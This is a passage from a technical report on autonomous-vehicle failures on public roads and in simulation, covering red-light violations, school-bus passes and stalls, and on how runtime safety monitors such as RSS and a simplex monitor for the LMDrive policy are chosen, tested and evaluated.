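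| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, stopping incompletely or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one failure, so the rows can't be added together.

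In some of the red-light cases, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something there caused the software to fail. NHTSA understands that Tesla has "taken action to address the issue" there, but doesn't describe the action.

The second row includes cars that entered the opposing lane during a turn. These are cut turns if the car took the correct branch. The third row is harder to classify because a car that goes straight from a left-turn lane may be following its route from the wrong lane or may have missed a left turn. NHTSA doesn't give the planned routes, so its figures don't show how many of these cars took a wrong turn.

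When NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in December, the count had reached 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four media accounts, according to EVMagz. News of an investigation can prompt more drivers to complain, so the increase doesn't show that FSD was getting worse. The investigation was still active when CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported on a separate inquiry into the same software. NHTSA has not published a cause. One of its main questions is whether drivers get enough warning to intervene, since some complained that the car gave no sign of what it was about to do.

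### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so, or stopped and then drove past. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an Atlanta television station showed one such case. By early December, Austin's school district had documented 19 more, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Waymo said a software fault contributed to cases where its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. It updated the software by 17 November and claimed that its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It refused the district's request to suspend service during school hours. The violations continued after the recall.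 The district's count stood at 23 when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

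1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

Replies came too late during the outage, but in this case the agent's reply was wrong and the car acted on it. A better network might have recognized the signals without asking, but the car had already stopped correctly when the agent overruled it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

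Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo says none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and its claim to outperform human drivers may be true. Testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

### Construction zones on freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and called the repeated entries into active work zones an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It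 suspended freeway rides in all its cities but continued testing with people behind the wheel. Neither Waymo nor the DMV explained why the cars had entered the zones. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's standing general order, the federal rule behind the crash reports in the Tesla investigation, covers crashes, so a car that blocks a junction for half an hour without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report. Most evidence of such failures therefore depends on someone noticing them. In the Tesla investigation, 44 of the 58 incidents came from complaints. The Waymo that passed the school bus in January had no one inside, but cameras on the bus recorded it. A district without cameras on its buses might have reported no violations.

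On 28 April 2026, California's DMV adopted rules that expand reporting on immobilized vehicles, system failures, hard braking, collisions and miles driven (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Police can now cite a company for a moving violation when nobody is driving (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). Since 1 July, state law has required operators to let emergency crews reach a human within 30 seconds. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis remain in force (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026).

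Reporting stoppages to a state agency doesn't make the numbers public. Waymo first claimed that its count of stoppages during the outage was a trade secret, and in March 2026 it declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The city had the same problem in 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) says that Cruise didn't disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, has asked the CPUC to require companies to give local authorities, on request, the number, duration and location of stoppages.

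City records supply some of the missing data. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says that San Francisco bus drivers recorded over 100 problems with Waymos and that the city logged dozens of incidents each month. These counts depend on who was there and whether they filed a report.

Wrong turns are the least visible failure, because a robotaxi that misses a turn and legally drives around the block doesn't crash or get stuck. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced wrong turns, but such accounts don't show how often they happen.

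Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. The cars could still stall often, because stopping whenever the driving policy has low confidence may prevent crashes but block an ambulance.

### Why the cause is hard to assign

A deployed system relies on hand-written rules, maps and procedures for remote staff as well as learned networks. An error in any of these can make the car move in the same way as an error in a network.

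Experts can disagree about where the fault lies even when the company gives a cause. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The staffing evidence supports him. But the cars sent so many requests because of a precaution Waymo had designed into them for its early deployment, and part of its remedy was a software update. A learned component also contributed if a network's uncertainty about dark traffic signals triggered the requests, but Waymo hasn't said what triggered them.

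It can be unclear which Tesla product was driving. A Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The headline of *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) names "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot". Autopilot is a simpler system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from traffic, so anyone trying to trace the crash to a particular network needs to know which system was on.

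A recall notice also doesn't show whether a learned component failed, because "software" can mean retrained parameters, a new rule or a changed threshold. These cases therefore can't establish how often learned driving policies fail on the road, and no investigator has traced any of the failures to a learned component.

### How the road record compares with simulation

Several failures on public roads resemble failures in simulation. FSD's alleged red-light violations resemble those of LMDrive, which ran a red light even from a standstill, and FSD's entries into opposing lanes resemble the turns TransFuser cut at night. Waymo's mixed record on flooded streets resembles that of TFv6, which hit an obstacle in one test and refused to pass one in another. These similarities show that such failures can happen outside a simulator, but not that they have the same causes on the road as in simulation.

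By Waymo's account, its cars stalled in San Francisco because they were waiting for an answer, not because of the inertia problem, though the stalls look like simulated ones from outside. Training the network on more examples of cars setting off would therefore not have shortened the wait. The thresholds also differ. The CPUC counts it as a stoppage when a robotaxi stands for 150 seconds because it needs help, but CARLA's blocked rule allows 180 seconds.

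CARLA's leaderboard doesn't simulate remote staff, who can answer late or wrongly, and its list of infractions omits passing a stopped school bus. It penalizes failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, but its score doesn't include the 40 minutes an ambulance loses behind a stalled car. It also scores one car's route at a time, so a policy that paused for two minutes at a dark junction would lose little. When 800 cars in one city do the same thing, they can block each other and overwhelm the remote staff.

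## Choosing which failures a monitor should check

Engineers have to choose which properties a monitor checks, because each one adds false alarms, and each alarm makes the car do something, such as brake in traffic. They draw candidate properties from failures seen in simulators and on public roads, from traffic law, and from hazard analysis, in which a team works out on paper how a system could cause harm.

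### Where properties come from

Observed failures have the advantage of being known to happen. If a policy took wrong turns on most of its test routes, a direction check will have errors to catch, and the engineer can tune the check on recordings of those failures.

Test driving easily misses rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 kilometres on average, there is about a 37% chance that it won't occur in a 1,000-kilometre test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this kind of reasoning in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to argue against relying on test mileage. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a car matches them would take more than 30 million miles, and testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

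Observed failures are also specific to the policy that produced them. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li and colleagues gave LMDrive two checks based on studies of other policies, and neither ever raised an alarm.

Traffic law is written independently of any policy's record of failures, so it covers rare and serious situations, such as a stopped school bus, before a car has mishandled one. Much of it is also precise enough for a monitor to check. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025) reports that its specification language captures 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code.

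A car can obey every traffic rule and still go the wrong way, since turning right is legal even when the route goes left. The law is also vague on the most important points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point to the duty of care in tort law, which requires "reasonable care" towards others without defining it as a distance or a speed.

Hazard analysis can reveal failures that nobody has seen and no law mentions. A widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls the car, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the brake, the answers might be:

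- The policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian in the car's path.
- It brakes hard on a clear road, and the car behind hits it.
- It brakes too late to stop before a red light.
- It releases the brake too early, or holds it long after the road has cleared.

The last of the four answers includes a stall, and each answer can become a property for a monitor to check. The diagram also includes people, so a team could have asked in advance what would happen if a remote worker wrongly told the car that a school bus wasn't loading.

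ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera working as designed may not show a pedestrian beyond the headlights. Developers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard among the approaches emerging because older safety methods suit machine learning poorly.

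A hazard analysis depends on what its team can imagine. Few teams would have predicted the target-point shortcut, for example. The analysis also doesn't show how often a hazard will occur, so it can produce a long list with no obvious order.

### Criteria for choosing

The obvious first criterion for choosing failures is how often they occur. The frequencies must come from the policy that the monitor will supervise, because failure rates can differ greatly between two versions of the same network.

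Severity often depends on speed. Popov and colleagues built a statistical model that classes accidents above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as serious and slower ones as minor, because severe injuries become likely above that speed in collisions between two cars. In the model, overlooking a hazard contributes most to serious accidents on fast roads between intersections, but at low speed it is more harmful at intersections. A developer could therefore justify different alarm thresholds in different places.

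The 15 m/s severity boundary is too high for collisions with pedestrians, which the model leaves out. It would also count a stalled car as a minor failure because the car's own speed is zero, even though a lorry could run into it at full speed.

A monitor must also be able to observe the condition it checks. Toledo's monitors use scene graphs, which represent road users, lanes and signals as nodes and their relations as edges. In CARLA, a program builds these graphs from the simulator's records, so they are exact. But they can include a pedestrian completely hidden behind a truck, whom no real sensor would detect. Junctions are difficult even with perfect data. A car crossing one may be on several overlapping lane segments, so it's unclear which other vehicles share its lane.

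Toledo also trained vision-language models to produce scene graphs from camera images. The best one scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes missed and invented relations, but it took 5.42 seconds per image and was given the correct outline of every object. Without those outlines, the best score was 0.74, at 4.81 seconds per image. A car at 29 km/h travels about 39 metres in 4.81 seconds. The graphs also leave out lane boundaries, intersections and traffic lights, so a monitor couldn't use them to check for wrong turns, cut turns or red-light violations.

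Warning time matters because a correct alarm can come too late. If a car at 29 km/h starts braking 0.3 seconds after an alarm and slows at 4 m/s², it needs about 10.5 metres to stop. If the alarm came 8 metres before the stop line at a red light, the car would stop about 2.5 metres past the line.

The remaining criteria are how often the monitor raises false alarms and what the car can do after a detection. Even perfect detection is of little use in the car if no available response would improve the situation, though the monitor's log may still help developers.

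The table applies the criteria to five failures. The frequencies come from Jaeger and colleagues' retrained TransFuser. The model received target points except where the table mentions commands. The other entries are judgements about ordinary city driving.

| Failure | Frequency per km | Severity | What the monitor must observe | Warning time | Typical false alarm | Response that can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
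| Wrong turn | 0.86 with commands, 0.00 with target points (all route deviations) | Usually a detour, but high on a one-way street | Planned path and route | Seconds, if the plan shows the turn before the junction | The road bends before the turn | Correct the plan before the junction, find a new route after it |
| Cut turn | Not counted separately | High if traffic is approaching | Planned path, lane edges, oncoming traffic | Often a second or two | The lane map is slightly wrong | Hand over to a controller that keeps to the lane |
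| Stall | 0.21 (blocked) | Low at the kerb, high in front of an ambulance | Speed, throttle and any reason to wait | None before the stall, but often some before it harms others | The car is waiting for someone the monitor can't detect | Hand over to a controller that can set off safely, or ask remote staff |
| Vehicle collision | 0.74 | Rises steeply with speed | Gap and both vehicles' speeds | From seconds to almost none | A car in the next lane seems to be in the way | Brake, or swerve if there is room |
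| Red-light violation | 0.20 | High if cross traffic is moving | Light, the lane it controls, and the stop line | Until the car can no longer stop before the line | The light belongs to another lane | Brake before the line, clear the junction after it |

Collisions are frequent and severe enough to be worth checking, and a monitor can measure the gap to nearby objects without knowing the route. The right response to a red-light violation is also clear, but the monitor must match each light to the correct lane. Stalls are easy to measure but hard to tell from necessary stops.

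The timing of a correction matters most for wrong turns. If the route goes left and the car safely turns right, it loses a few minutes. But if a monitor detects the error when the car is already halfway into the right-hand street and forces the planned left turn, the car swings back across the junction, where other drivers don't expect it. A direction check should therefore correct the plan only while the car is still approaching the junction. Once the car has committed to a branch that is open to it, it is safer to finish the turn and find a new route.

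### How many alarms are true

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of route deviations in time and raises 0.1 false alarms per kilometre. Both figures are assumptions. If *r* is the number of failures per kilometre, *d* the share that the monitor detects and *f* the number of false alarms per kilometre, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\text{share true} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + f}$$

For the TransFuser that followed commands, the monitor would raise 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.69 true alarms and 0.1 false alarms per kilometre, so about 87% of its alarms would be true. The version with target points had no deviations, so the monitor would raise only false alarms, still at 0.1 per kilometre.

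Jaeger and colleagues recorded no deviations over roughly 180 kilometres driven with target points, in nine runs of 16 routes. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.017 per kilometre, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, only about 12% of the alarms would be true.

A low share of true alarms can be acceptable if the failure is severe and the response is cheap. If a timely alarm prevents harm *S* and a needless response costs *C*, the monitor does more good than harm when

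$$r\,d\,S > f\,C$$

For the policy that follows commands, a monitor is worth using if preventing a deviation does at least about 15% as much good as a needless response does harm. Suppose a monitor with the same accuracy checks for a collision that happens once in 10,000 kilometres. Only about one alarm in 1,250 is true, so preventing the collision has to do enough good to outweigh the harm of about 1,250 needless responses. That seems reasonable if the response is to ease off the throttle for half a second. It's much harder to defend if the response is an emergency stop, because each stop could cause a rear-end crash.

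This calculation treats the false-alarm rate as fixed, but that rate can change with the policy. A policy that plans smooth paths close to the lane centre may trigger fewer false direction alarms than one whose planned paths wander. Engineers therefore need to measure *r* and *f* again after every major change to the policy.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Braking is the natural response to a collision risk because it works quickly and doesn't require the car to know where it is going. But braking at every alarm can replace one failure with another. A car that brakes while cutting a turn may stop in the opposing lane, and one that brakes after entering a junction may block it. Braking also doesn't help a car that has already stalled.

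A car can also stay stopped after the danger has passed, because a policy with the inertia problem may not start moving again. When Li and colleagues added a braking monitor to LMDrive, the driving score fell because needless stops repeatedly left the car blocked. A braking rule therefore needs conditions for both starting and ending a stop.

Handing control to a simpler fallback controller after an alarm allows the car to keep moving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a standard version called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives for as long as possible, a decision module checks for danger, and a simpler baseline controller takes over when necessary until conditions are safe again. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, because the safety argument depends on the decision module and the baseline controller.

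The baseline controller still has to be able to drive. In Li and colleagues' design, the car switches to CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program, for at least one second. It drives 40% slower, keeps five metres behind other vehicles and doesn't change lanes. But it gets the map and the positions of all road users from the simulator. A baseline controller on a real car would depend on sensors, and if it used the same perception software as the policy, both could fail to detect the same pedestrian.

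Toledo describes a milder intervention that adjusts the policy's control outputs when a violation is imminent, and reports that it reduced infractions in three driving systems. Small adjustments could help a car that is drifting towards a lane edge, but they can't correct a plan that leads into the wrong street.

Replanning suits wrong turns. The navigation software computes a new route from the car's current position, as a phone does when a driver misses a turn. Replanning doesn't remove an immediate danger, so something else must control the car safely until the new route arrives. It also won't get a stopped car moving unless the new route happens to change what the policy does.

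Remote staff can interpret situations that confuse the software, such as a police officer's gestures, but they are too slow to prevent an imminent collision. Requests for their help can also queue up quickly, as they did during the San Francisco outage. False alarms would add to the queue even on ordinary days. If 800 cars average 20 km/h and each raises 0.1 false alarms per kilometre, they generate 1,600 calls an hour. At 30 seconds per call, answering them would keep about 13 people constantly busy.

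If the car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that leaves as little risk as the circumstances allow. The best place might be a parking bay or the hard shoulder. Stopping at once in a traffic lane is simpler and may be the only option after a severe fault, but it can leave the car with traffic passing on both sides, as happened to the Baidu cars that stopped on Wuhan's ring road. To reach a better place, the car needs a controller that can still steer and detect traffic, which often means a working fallback controller.

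### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) combines a property for preventing collisions with a response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They started from the duty of care and five common-sense rules, including that a driver should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. RSS is an example of choosing a property for the severity of the failure it prevents. They derived its distance rule from a worst case, without counting crashes.

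The worst case for a car following another is that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The rear car may keep accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

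Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for *a*, 4 m/s² for *b*<sub>min</sub> and 8 m/s² for *b*<sub>max</sub>. If both cars drive at 15 m/s, the rear car covers 4.6 metres before braking and 30.4 metres while braking. The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 20.9 metres. Changing the response time or the front car's speed gives these results:

| Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Response time | Minimum gap |
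|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 20.9 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 1 s | 38.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 2.57 s | 81.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 m/s | 0.3 s | 35.0 m |

Toledo's fastest fine-tuned model took 2.57 seconds to respond to one image. A monitor that waited for the model's scene graph would have to keep the car almost 82 metres behind the one in front, even with no delay in the brakes.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A monitor can check this rule from current measurements, without predicting what the front car will do. The proof that the rear car won't hit the front one relies on *b*<sub>min</sub> being smaller than *b*<sub>max</sub>. Under this condition, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so a safe distance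 at both moments is enough.

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking limits. If the front car brakes harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>, the rear car may hit it. Raising *b*<sub>max</sub> covers more cases but makes the car drive more defensively. In the extreme, the formula treats every moving car as stationary, and the required gap in the example rises from 20.9 to 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such defensive driving would block traffic, and want regulators to help set the values. Hasuo also mentions an extension that lets the car follow more closely by allowing it to swerve as well as brake.

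For two cars driving towards each other, RSS adds their stopping distances, which is relevant when a car cuts a turn and enters the opposing lane. With Hasuo's values, a car following another needs a gap of about 8 metres when both drive at 8 m/s. If the two cars are instead driving towards each other at 8 m/s, the gap must be about 23 metres, assuming that both brake at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states safety theorems for both cases in a formal model, treating them separately because a car must stop before it changes gear to reverse.

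Proving an RSS rule correct doesn't protect a car that measures the gap wrongly. RSS also needs a separate rule for each type of situation, and Hasuo notes that covering all of them would take enormous effort. In a simplex architecture, the rules can still protect the car in the situations they cover, while the advanced controller handles the rest without a proven guarantee.

The distance rule doesn't detect wrong turns or stalls, and it can keep a car stationary, because RSS forbids a stopped car to set off if the gap ahead is too small. The minimum gap between two stationary cars is 14 centimetres with a response time of 0.3 seconds, but 1.5 metres with a response time of one second. Under the single-lane rule with the one-second response time, a car that had stopped one metre behind a broken-down van would have to stay there until the van moved.

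## Direction and progress properties and a test of them

RSS can't detect a wrong turn or a needless stop. Li, Zhang and colleagues judged, on weak evidence, that these two failures were the dominant ones, and built a monitor for LMDrive that checks for them. When they ran it in CARLA, neither check raised an alarm. The formulas partly explain that result and also show how to write better checks.

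### The direction property

LMDrive plans a short series of waypoints. The monitor takes the last one, which lies *w*<sub>x</sub> metres to the side of the car and *w*<sub>y</sub> metres ahead, and computes its bearing:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{w_x}{w_y + \epsilon}\right)$$

A bearing of zero is straight ahead, and negative values are to the left. The tiny constant ε prevents a division by zero. For a left turn, the property is

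$$\varphi_1 = \Box\,(\neg\,\text{in junction} \;\wedge\; c = \text{left} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta < -20^\circ)$$

The box stands for "always", and *c* is the route planner's current command. The formula means that whenever the command is "left" and the car has not yet entered the junction, the last waypoint must bear at least 20 degrees to the left. For a right turn, it must bear at least 20 degrees to the right. Li and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, to separate plans that turn from plans that go straight at typical CARLA intersections. For a waypoint 10 metres ahead, 20 degrees means 3.6 metres to the side.

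The property applies only before the junction because the monitor measures the bearing from the car's current heading. Near the end of a left turn, the car already faces the new street and a correct plan runs straight ahead, but the command is still "left". Without the junction condition, the monitor flagged such plans as direction errors and took control needlessly. It now looks up the junction's boundaries on CARLA's map and suspends the check inside them. As a result, it can't detect a plan that is correct when the car enters the junction but becomes wrong halfway through.

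### The stuck property

The other property concerns cars that try to move and can't:

$$\varphi_2 = \Box\,(\text{throttle} > 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,30]}\; v > 0.1)$$

The diamond means "eventually", here within 30 frames, and *v* is the speed in metres per second. The simulation runs at 20 frames a second, so this bounded progress property requires a car that applies more than 20% throttle to exceed 0.1 m/s within 1.5 seconds. Li and colleagues had in mind a policy that plans a path into a stopped vehicle, so the controller applies throttle but the car doesn't move.

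The minimum speed is very low. A car moving at 0.11 m/s satisfies the property, although it would need three minutes to cross a 20-metre junction.

The formula can also raise a false alarm. If a policy presses the throttle for a single frame at a red light and then waits, the property is false because the car has not moved 1.5 seconds later. Li and colleagues evaluate their properties with counters, which may behave differently from the formula. A counter that resets whenever the throttle drops would avoid this false alarm, but it would miss a stuck car whose policy keeps pressing and releasing the throttle. Anyone who reuses the property has to choose which of these behaviours they want.

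### Switching to the fallback controller

The monitor uses the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 and which engineers have used in the Boeing 777's flight controller. LMDrive is the advanced controller, and CARLA's Traffic Manager is the simpler baseline.

LMDrive drives only while the system stays within the safety envelope, the set of all states in which both properties hold. At each frame, the system works as follows:

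1. The decision module evaluates the direction and stuck properties.
2. If either is false, the Traffic Manager takes over and its waypoints replace LMDrive's.
3. The Traffic Manager keeps control for at least 20 frames, or about one second.
4. After that, LMDrive gets control back as soon as both properties hold again.

The minimum of 20 frames stops control from switching rapidly back and forth between two controllers with different plans. During a takeover, the monitor also raises the steering limit by 20%, so that the car can correct its path, and lowers the throttle limit by 40%. The checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds per frame.

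One second is short for a turn, however. Suppose the monitor detects a wrong plan two metres before a junction, and the Traffic Manager drives at 3 m/s. After one second, the car is one metre inside the junction, where the direction property no longer applies. Both properties therefore hold, and LMDrive regains control with almost the whole turn ahead. If it still plans to take the wrong branch, nothing stops it. It would be safer to keep the Traffic Manager in control until the car has left the junction.

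The fallback doesn't suit a stuck car well, either. The Traffic Manager keeps its distance from other vehicles and doesn't change lanes, so a car pressed against a stopped vehicle would probably just stop pushing. Once the throttle is released, the stuck property holds again, so LMDrive would regain control after a second and could push against the same vehicle until the next alarm.

Li and colleagues claim that if the decision module classifies every state correctly, the car never executes an LMDrive action that violates either property. This can't be true of the stuck property, because a violation becomes known only after the car has carried out 30 frames of throttle commands.

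The guarantee is also weaker than the one simplex normally offers. A standard safety argument requires a verified fallback controller and a switch early enough for that controller to keep the system safe. This monitor's envelope contains the planned direction, the command, the speed and whether the car is in a junction, but no distance to any other road user, so the Traffic Manager may take over when a collision is already unavoidable.

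### What happened in the test

Li and colleagues tested LMDrive on 16 CARLA routes in eight towns. Four routes were at night, five in rain, three in dense fog and four on clear days. They ran each version of the system five times on every route, with a different random seed each time.

The researchers trained the preference-tuned version of LMDrive further on 51,124 examples from a single town, each of which ranks the expert's action above two or three worse ones. In the versions with enriched text, a program uses facts from the simulator to rewrite LMDrive's instructions so that they connect the manoeuvre with the hazards around it. For example, the original text might contain "turn left" and, separately, a warning about pedestrians. The enriched text combines them into an instruction to turn left after yielding to a pedestrian who is crossing five metres away.

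The table shows average results, with 95% confidence intervals for the driving score. A higher infraction penalty means fewer or less serious infractions.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.54 ± 3.00 | 48.3 | 0.729 |
| Original, with monitor | 34.10 ± 2.25 | 45.5 | 0.785 |
| Preference-tuned | 32.49 ± 3.34 | 44.9 | 0.754 |
| Preference-tuned, with monitor | 33.17 ± 1.42 | 44.5 | 0.787 |
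| Preference-tuned, with enriched text | 40.45 ± 3.79 | 51.9 | 0.789 |
| Preference-tuned, with enriched text and monitor | 35.74 ± 1.37 | 48.6 | 0.754 |
| Preference-tuned, with emergency braking | 22.02 ± 4.07 | 33.7 | 0.658 |

Without enriched text, both models did slightly better with the monitor, but the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers logged every alarm in three repetitions of the 16 routes for the preference-tuned model, with and without enriched text. In these 96 runs, the direction and stuck properties raised no alarms, so the Traffic Manager never took over. The preference-tuned model's small gains therefore can't come from takeovers, and they are well within the confidence intervals. The original model's gain is harder to interpret because the logs don't cover it.

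One version of the paper concludes from the comparison that VLAs need monitors that account for the driver's intent. Another version reports the combination of monitor and enriched text as a negative result. That fits the evidence better, because the monitor never intervened and so the comparison can't show that its properties are useful.

#### The effect of fixed control limits

With enriched text, adding the monitor lowered the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74, although no property had fired. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to limits that the monitor's code applies at every frame, even without an alarm. The code caps steering at 0.8 and throttle at 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. Without enriched text, LMDrive plans gentle manoeuvres that rarely reach these limits. With it, the model receives hazard information earlier and steers harder to avoid the hazards. The steering cap then prevents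 the car from completing the manoeuvre, so it ends up on neither its original path nor the planned one.

The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, between 36.66 and 37.11, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. If the intervals are independent and roughly symmetrical, the drop is about 4.7 ± 4.0 points. A separate experiment with three repetitions found a larger drop, from 43.8 to 36.0, so the monitor probably lowers the score of the version with enriched text.

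The evidence that the control limits cause the harm is less direct. Because there were no takeovers, the limits are the only part of the monitor known to have affected the car, so they are the likely cause. But the researchers didn't report how often steering exceeded 0.8, and they didn't run the monitor without the limits, which would have tested this explanation with little extra work. Any evaluation of a monitor needs a similar control experiment, in which all of the monitor's code runs but its alarms have no effect.

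#### The effect of emergency braking

The researchers also tried a monitor based on time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing that gap. The monitor applied the emergency brake when the time to collision fell below two seconds. The driving score dropped from 32.49 to 22.02, and this time the confidence intervals don't overlap.

A time to collision of two seconds is a common threshold for collision warnings, but it triggers the brake in many ordinary situations. A car driving at 8 m/s towards a queue 15 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.9 seconds, but it needs only eight metres to stop at a comfortable 4 m/s², so emergency braking is unnecessary. Once the car has stopped, its time to collision is no longer below the threshold, so the monitor releases the brake. The car sets off, and the same thing can happen a few metres further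 on. Li and colleagues found that cars repeatedly stopped and restarted until CARLA ended the route because the agent was blocked. The inertia problem may have made this worse.

The infraction penalty also got worse, from 0.754 to 0.658, although the cars covered less distance and braked more. Other vehicles may have hit them from behind, but the paper doesn't break the infractions down by type. The stuck property would not have detected these stalls if the emergency brake also cut the throttle, as such brakes usually do.

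### Why neither property fired

Good driving is unlikely to explain the monitor's lack of alarms here, since the monitored cars completed less than half of the distance on average. Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, found that LMDrive often leaves its route. They recorded 17.13 route deviations compared with 5.86 red-light violations, averaged over the short, medium and long routes of LMDrive's own benchmark.

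The tests didn't use the preference-tuned weights. About 40% of the tuning examples were turns, so the tuned model may make fewer wrong turns. But its driving score and route completion were no better than the original model's, so a large improvement is doubtful. The paper doesn't list what ended the 96 runs, so what follows is inferred from the formulas and from other tests of LMDrive.

#### The direction property should have raised false alarms

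As written, the direction property can be violated by a car that is driving correctly. Suppose the route turns left, the command changes to "left" 20 metres before the junction, and LMDrive plans 10 metres ahead. The correct plan at that point runs straight along the lane, so its last waypoint has a bearing of zero, and we would expect the monitor to raise a false alarm.

If the turn is an arc with a radius of eight metres that starts at the edge of the junction, the bearing changes as follows:

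| Distance to the junction | Bearing of the last waypoint on a correct plan | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m or more | 0° | False |
| 3 m | 17° left | False |
| 2 m | 23° left | True |
| 0 m | 36° left | True |

The property becomes true only about 2.5 metres before the junction. A car that correctly waits at a red light before turning left would also trigger it, because the car's waypoints lie at its own position and the bearing is therefore zero while it waits.

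Good driving therefore can't explain why there were no alarms. The command may have changed to "left" or "right" only when the car was already entering the junction, in which case the check would almost never apply. LMDrive's training data give this some support. Shao, Hu and colleagues (2024) cut the expert's recordings into clips with one navigation instruction each, and a clip for a left turn begins at the frame where the expert starts to turn. However, some of their instructions announce a turn a certain number of metres in advance. Similarly, in an example of enriched text from Li and colleagues, the instruction to turn left comes when the junction is still 20 metres away.

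The other possibility is that the program contains a condition the formula leaves out, such as a maximum distance to the junction. The researchers have released their code, and anyone who wants to use the property should first check the code for such a condition.

#### Failures that the direction property doesn't cover

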